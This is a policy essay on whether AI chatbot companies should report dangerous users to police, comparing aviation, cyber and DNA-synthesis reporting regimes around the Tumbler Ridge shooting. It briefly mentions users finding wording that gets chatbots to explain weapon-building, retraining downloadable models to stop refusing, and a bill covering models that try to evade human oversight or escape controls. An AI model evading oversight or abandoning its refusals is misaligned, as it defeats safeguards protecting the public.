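On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 so that crews could learn from each other's narrow escapes. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA because it could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

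A pilot who has strayed onto the wrong runway, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the pilot and add the rest to a public database. If the problem looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

A pilot who reports a mistake gets limited immunity in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This immunity applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days, did not act deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes.

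NASA has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust the system. It is much less clear how many lives the system has saved. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, but over the decades they had also gained better training, collision alarms and devices that warn of approaching ground. The FAA also began requiring the ground-warning devices after the TWA crash, so no one can credit the safety record to the reports alone. The reports also can't be used to calculate how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to report it.

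Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data and found that since 2011 helicopters near the airport had set off an airliner's collision alarm at least once a month.

The system suits honest error because the person who made the mistake has the information and also wants to avoid repeating it. Forgiving that person does little harm, since punishment does little to prevent slips. A user planning a shooting does not want to be stopped and will not file a report. Somebody else has to report the user, and removing the name would make the report useless to the police. NASA also treats crimes differently from errors. If a report describes a crime, NASA leaves the names in and passes it to the Department of Justice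 and the FAA.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who reports on whom | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU explosives precursors | Seller on customer | Reasonable grounds to suspect illegal explosives | 24 hours | National contact point | Depends on national law | Hardly any public figures |
| DNA synthesis (US guidance) | Supplier on customer | Dangerous sequence and no convincing purpose | No fixed number of hours | FBI | No special immunity | No general duty; disguised orders get through |
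| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Victim on its own incident | Substantial incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | US cybersecurity agency | No suit based on the report | Over a year late; may attract trivial reports |
| NIS2 | Victim on its own incident | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | National response team or authority | Reporting does not add liability | Uneven national adoption |
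| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer on its own product | Flaw under active attack, or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and EU agency | Reporting does not add liability | Unrepaired flaws could leak |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mostly aviation staff on their own mistakes | Any safety concern | None; 10 days for immunity | NASA | Anonymity; no penalty for honest error | Cannot measure how common a problem is |

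### Which features fit AI misuse

The contact point for explosives would suit AI misuse reports with almost no changes. A hardware shop in Belgium has a police number that someone answers at any hour, whereas OpenAI had to ask British Columbia how to reach the RCMP after the shooting. A similar number for AI developers would be useful whether or not the law required anyone to call it.

Europe's staggered deadlines for cyberattacks would also work well for threats of violence. A reviewer who finds a planned attack on a school can phone in the place and time immediately and send the conversation later. With a single deadline, the reviewer would have to choose between a quick report and a complete one. But even 24 hours is far too long if the attack is planned for the next morning, so for violence a fixed period can only be an outer limit.

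The two-stage check on DNA orders suits biology and hacking, where honest users often have documents to show. A security tester, for example, can produce a contract with the client. A user who describes a violent fantasy or is writing a crime novel has no such document, so the method offers little help with the users who are hardest to judge. Even in biology, requiring documents from every student who asks about a virus would be burdensome.

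Laws about exploited flaws suggest that AI developers could report methods of misuse without naming users. If users have found wording that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, for example, the developer can report that wording to a government AI institute and to its competitors. Such a report would not have stopped Van Rootselaar, whose flagged messages, as far as anyone has described them, contained no technical method to report.

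Aviation's immunity is better suited to developers and their staff than to their users. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a flag, then rereads the conversation a week later and realises it was serious. Today that reviewer may fear blame, and the company may fear a lawsuit. A confidential report to a body outside the company could warn other developers about the misleading sign that caused the mistake. If the user is still dangerous, though, the reviewer also has to call the police that day and give them the user's name.

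## Whether the law should compel AI companies to report

A legislature that wants AI companies to report dangerous users has to decide how sure a company must be before it reports someone, and whether it must look for such people. The second question may matter more, though public debate since the Tumbler Ridge shooting has concentrated on the first.

### The proposals and their backers

The narrowest proposal is a duty to report threats that are credible and imminent. In February 2026, David Eby, British Columbia's premier, backed a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence, which leaves open whether the violence must be imminent. Emily Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor, told The Canadian Press that police should investigate when a company has real concerns about people's safety, "even if it's not imminent". She supports trying to write such a law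 but objects to treating it as an easy fix that Parliament overlooked. The Canadian Press reported that Marc Miller, the responsible minister, told British Columbia's attorney general in June that Ottawa prefers guidelines. Courts could also create a narrow duty without a statute, an approach Anat Lior argued for in Lawfare.

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports as banks do. Banks must report when they have reason to suspect a crime, so the same rule would require a chatbot company to report many users even though its own reviewers doubted they were dangerous.

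Some Canadian commentators propose sending the reports to an independent "digital safety commission", where trained threat assessors would decide which ones the police see. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting and make the decisions more accountable. He objects that the assessors would still be working from fragments of conversation, and that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations. Parliament could give the assessors more to work from by letting them check gun licences and police files. His complaint about scanning is fair, but it also applies to the voluntary reporting he prefers.

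The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a report by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which proposes requiring AI companies to write, publish and follow a violence escalation policy. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. The company would use its own judgement about messages that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct a user in crisis to the 988 helpline. It would have no general duty to monitor, and its accountability would depend on whether it carried out the policy in good faith. A similarly structured Illinois bill, *SB3261*, would require large chatbot providers to write, publish and comply with a public safety and child protection plan. It went to a Senate committee in February 2026.

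Others would require only disclosure, which is roughly the approach of Bill C-34. Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish which facts determine whether they make a referral, such as a target, a weapon or a date, and to tell users about a referral once the danger has passed. Owen and Hayes favour published safety plans, risk assessments and a regulator. They worry that a law focused on reporting would neglect how companies design their chatbots.

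Diab opposes any legal duty to report. He wants the federal and provincial governments to negotiate agreements with the other large developers instead, like the one Canada's AI minister obtained from OpenAI.

On 3 December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 21 signatories complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. They also asked to meet the companies, according to a staff report on the news site FingerLakes1.com, *New York prosecutors press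 AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). They did not ask legislators for a reporting law. A company that took the letter literally would still report more people than OpenAI's threshold requires, because "serious" is a looser word than "imminent".

### The Tumbler Ridge account under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would probably have applied to the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. The account's messages about gun violence had no known target or date. The last column uses the earlier illustration of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, in which strict reviewers referred about 600 harmless people and more lenient reviewers referred about 6,000.

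| Proposal | Would OpenAI have reported the account? | Who would have received the report? | Harmless people reported as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report credible, imminent threats | Probably not | RCMP | About 600 |
| The same duty without imminence | Probably | RCMP | About 6,000 |
| Suspicious activity reports | Almost certainly | A government database | From 6,000 to 1.2 million |
| Expert clearinghouse | Probably, if suspicion were enough | Threat assessors, who might alert the RCMP | At least 6,000, though police would see fewer |
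| Duty to publish and follow a policy | Only if the policy covered it | RCMP | Depends on the policy |
| Disclosure of criteria and counts | The law would not require it | RCMP, if anyone | Depends on the company |
| Negotiated voluntary standards | Yes, under OpenAI's revised criteria | RCMP | Unknown |

A duty limited to imminent threats would have changed nothing in June 2025, because OpenAI's reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning and did not find it. Laidlaw predicts that a statutory threshold would differ little from OpenAI's own. If she is right, a law that Parliament passed because of Tumbler Ridge would not have covered the account that prompted it, which is a problem for Eby.

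Cheon and colleagues propose a slightly wider rule. It would normally require an imminent danger and an identifiable target, but would make an exception for concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, if a human reviewer confirms that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Nobody has described such preparations in the June messages, so the rule would probably not have covered her case either.

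A suspicious activity report would have existed, but someone would have had to find it. The best opportunity was when police returned the seized guns. The lawful owner, not Van Rootselaar, asked for them, so an officer who searched the database only for the owner's name would have found nothing. Police would have needed a rule requiring them to search for everyone in the household.

A clearinghouse with access to police files might have handled this case best. Its assessors could have considered the messages together with the mental health visits and the seizure of the guns, which OpenAI couldn't do. But one public body would then hold the private conversations of thousands of harmless people together with their police records. Designing a clearinghouse around this case is also easy now that we know which file mattered.

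OpenAI would presumably have complied with a duty to follow a published policy, since it says it applied its threshold. People outside the company could have criticized the threshold before anyone died, but few of them were thinking about it then.

None of this deals with the second account. AsiaOne reported that, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plot the attack for months. If she did so on the second account, even the narrowest duty would have applied, but OpenAI did not discover that account until after the attack. Cheon and colleagues argue that the deciding factor was where OpenAI set its threshold, not whether it could find such conversations. That is right about June 2025 but may be wrong about the following months. The court-ordered release of her conversations, due on 8 December, could change several entries in the table.

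### The case for compulsion

Reporting a user can expose what the company's own chatbot contributed to the user's plan, as Marple told The New York Times in an article reprinted by The Star. The company therefore has the most reason to stay silent when its chatbot contributed most, which may also be when the user is best prepared. A legal duty to report could require the company to send the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages.

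Companies' practices also vary for no good reason, so whether police hear about a threat may depend on which app the person used. Of the six companies whose documents Cheon and colleagues read, only OpenAI states that a human decides whether to refer a user.

Companies can easily drop voluntary promises. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a statutory duty to protect children from chatbots, points out that large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also choose when to disclose information. In August 2026, OpenAI would not tell The Washington Post how many users it had reported to police (Waldvogel and De Vynck, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*), but it published a quarterly figure at the end of October.

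A legal duty to report would protect the companies that do report. When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, many users were furious, and they could leave for a competitor that had announced nothing. If the law bound every large developer, none of them would lose customers by reporting. A duty would also help employees who want to report someone against their superiors' objections. The staff who favoured alerting police in June 2025 could cite only an internal policy, which their leaders could interpret as they liked.

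### The case against compulsion

Penalties for failing to report would lead companies to report ambiguous conversations, just as fines have led banks to file reports to protect themselves. Laidlaw doubts that the police could handle the reports. Diab's deeper objection is that a strict duty would turn technology companies into "private actors tasked with predicting violent crime" when they have neither the training nor the information to do so.

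Another question is what the state does with a report. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported over messages about a sheriff's office was charged with making written threats, although she had typed them only to Claude. Some threat statutes presuppose that another person received the threat or could see it, so Cheon and colleagues think whether words written only to an AI can qualify is a separate legal question. They would require a judge's approval before a referred conversation could be used to punish the user for the conversation itself, but prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. They model this proposal on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients.

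That safeguard would be much more important under a compulsory system. If companies report a few hundred people a quarter, a handful may face charges for what they told a chatbot, but with tens of thousands of reports, prosecutors would regularly learn of people who had said something alarming in private and done nothing else.

Laidlaw's prediction also weakens the general case for a narrow duty. A statute that copied OpenAI's threshold would add little at OpenAI. It could make a difference at a company that reports nobody, but outsiders can't tell whether any large developer does this, because most don't publish how many referrals they make. Christakis found similar secrecy about error rates. Legislators would do well to require those figures before deciding on a duty to report, since without them they cannot know how often developers fail to report.

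### How a duty can reward a company for not looking

Most drafters would probably require a company to report only what it actually knows about, as American law does for child-abuse material, because a duty to search could make the company a government agent under the Fourth Amendment. But a company could then reduce what it has to report by monitoring less.

In the illustrative example, the company's software flags 99 of the 100 future attackers, and its reviewers keep 89 of those cases and dismiss the other ten. Suppose a law fines a company $1 million each time it knows of a dangerous user and fails to report. After the ten dismissed users attack, investigators will find that the company's employees had read the conversations and cleared them. The company may persuade a court that it honestly saw no threat, but it faces up to $10 million in fines, and the victims' lawyers will have the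 reviewers' notes. A competitor with the same users and no scanning would owe nothing, because it would have noticed none of the 100 attackers.

Experience with child-abuse material is somewhat reassuring, because Yahoo and others still scan for it although the law does not require them to. But matching a file against known images takes little effort and seldom leads to disputes about what the company should have concluded, while such disputes would be constant with violence.

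I doubt OpenAI would turn off its scanning, given how bad that would look after the next shooting. But a company can quietly monitor less by raising the score at which software flags a conversation, hiring fewer reviewers or deleting chats sooner. Each change would have an innocent explanation, such as cost or privacy.

Legislators could respond by requiring companies to look. Several American states already require chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that this standard is uncertain and that software has trouble detecting passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a California bill called the PAUSE Act would require operators of companion chatbots to monitor conversations for credible statements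 of intent to harm others as well as oneself. The chatbot would warn the user after one such statement and, after another within 72 hours, stop replying until a person had reviewed the conversation. The operator could then lift the pause, close the account, or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities".

That bill would require a company to monitor conversations but let it choose whether to tell the police. This seems constitutionally safer than requiring both a search and a report, because the search mainly serves to interrupt a crisis. A court might still object if the conversations regularly reached prosecutors. The monitoring would also cover every user, which is Diab's objection to a clearinghouse.

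A milder remedy would be to require companies to disclose each year how many conversations their software flagged and what share of those a person read. A company whose flags halved while its number of users doubled would then face questions.

### Designing a safe harbour

A safe harbour could deal with part of the problem, but a badly designed one would make over-reporting worse. For a company that cares only about lawsuits, the lowest chance of an attack that makes a report worthwhile is

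p = W / (W + S)

where W is the average cost to the company of a wrong report and S is the expected cost of having stayed silent about someone who attacks. The earlier example set W at $1,000 and S at $10 million, which is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The next table shows how different kinds of protection would change the company's behaviour.

| Legal protection | W | S | Company reports anyone above |
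|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| For reports only | $100 | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| For reports and silence equally | $100 | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mainly for silence in good faith | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 101 |

Under the harm rule, with a ratio of 1,000 and a 10% chance that a report prevents the attack, the right cut-off was also one in 101. The usual safe harbour, which protects only those who report, moves the company further from that cut-off. Protecting both decisions equally changes nothing, because only the ratio between the two costs matters. To align the company's interests with everyone else's, the law would have to protect an honest decision not to report more than a decision to report. The dollar figures are guesses, but the conclusion holds as long as victims can sue for vastly more than a wrongly reported user can.

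That is hard to ask of a victim's family, so the protection should have conditions. It should apply only if a trained person has read the conversation, applied the company's published policy and recorded the reasons. The company should also have to operate a reasonable detection system, so that it would lose the protection if it stopped looking for misuse, though even this condition could raise the government agent problem. The protection should not cover reports that the company knows to be false or makes recklessly, or legal claims over what the chatbot told the attacker.

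Under such a law, the Tumbler Ridge families could still sue over ChatGPT's design. To win a claim over the failure to call police, they would have to prove their allegation that leaders overruled the safety staff to protect the company. The claim would fail if the reviewers simply misjudged a hard case. The New York University proposal also ties accountability to good faith.

### Users who move to models on their own computers

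Anyone with a reasonably powerful home computer can download an AI model and run it without an account. The developer never sees the conversation, so it has nothing to report. A law could require developers to build a reporting function into downloadable models, but users could delete it. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, and a model will suggest a helpline only if someone has trained it to.

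A duty to report gives dangerous users a reason to switch to models they can download, and they might not lose much by switching, because a person who wants to rehearse a shooting in words does not need the best model available. DeepSeek's developer lets people download its models, and DeepSeek was among the chatbots that did badly in a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*.

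It is unclear how many attackers would move to other models to avoid being reported. The known cases suggest that attackers are often careless. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after her ban. Livelsberger asked ChatGPT which phones he could activate anonymously, and apparently did not worry about who might read the question. But these are people whom companies or police found, and an attacker who planned everything with a model running at home might never be found this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, but its evidence is the popularity of romantic role-play, and people who leave for that reason are not hiding from the police.

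Even moderate displacement would matter, because most of the harmless users would stay. In the illustrative example, lenient review left 89 attackers among about 6,000 harmless people, or one in 68. If a third of those attackers had moved to home computers, about 59 would remain, or one in 102, just below the one in 101 needed to make reporting the whole group worthwhile. The police would receive nearly as many reports, but those reports would identify about 30 fewer attackers.

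Voluntary reporting has the same effect once people hear about it, and newspapers have covered every arrest so far. A statute would add to the publicity, and careful users could learn from its exact threshold what not to write. I doubt this alone is a good reason to reject a reporting duty, since most of the people it is meant to catch are not careful, though I wouldn't count on it to catch the careful ones.

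### Whether hacking and weapons are easier cases

Reviewers of a hacking case have less to predict, because the conversation often contains the crime itself. A mistaken warning also does less damage. If a company wrongly warns a hospital that someone may be inside its systems, the hospital's engineers lose a day, but police don't go to anyone's home. The volume also looks manageable, since Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations in a year, or just over two a day.

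Cheon and colleagues would still object to some of these reports, because they think a risk to property alone never justifies giving a private conversation to the state. Their view would rule out such reports for most data theft, though probably not for an attack on a hospital. A law could largely avoid the objection by requiring the company to warn the victim and send the technical signs of the attack to a security agency, without the conversation or the user's name. Police could ask a judge for those. In the United States, Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act to let companies volunteer the conversations as well, because the Act's emergency exception does not cover most hacking.

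A duty to warn identified victims of a computer break-in seems easier to justify than any duty to report violence. If an AI company mistakes a hired security tester for an intruder and warns the client, the client can clear up the mistake with one phone call.

Weapons cases are less clear. The possible harm is so great that even a small chance of preventing it could justify a report. But chatbot companies mostly see questions rather than purchases, and a duty to report every alarming question about a virus would produce so many reports about student coursework that the few real cases would be hard to find. A narrower duty could apply when a user seeks help with a step specific to making a weapon and also hides who they are or cannot explain the purpose. The reports should go to specialists who can judge the biology or chemistry, not to local police.

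de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, examined proposals to make companies monitor for catastrophic misuse, such as designing deadly viruses or hacking critical infrastructure, and report it. He would attach limits on how much data companies hand over and what officials may do with it, along with legal process and independent oversight. These safeguards are easier to apply to a few dozen weapons cases a year than to thousands of threats.

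Congress has so far shown more interest in AI systems that behave dangerously than in people who misuse them. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in July 2026, would give companies seven days to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department, including models that try to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would cover a model that escaped its controls, but companies might not have to report a person who designed a pathogen with a model that followed instructions.

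Displacement works differently for these crimes. Skilled hackers and weapons-makers can run a model at home more easily than most users, but they also gain more from the strongest models, many of which are available only through a company's servers. Some will therefore keep using those models, where reviewers can see their activity, and hide their identities, as the operator of the covert platform for virologists did. A company that reports such a user may be able to describe the project in detail without knowing who is behind it.
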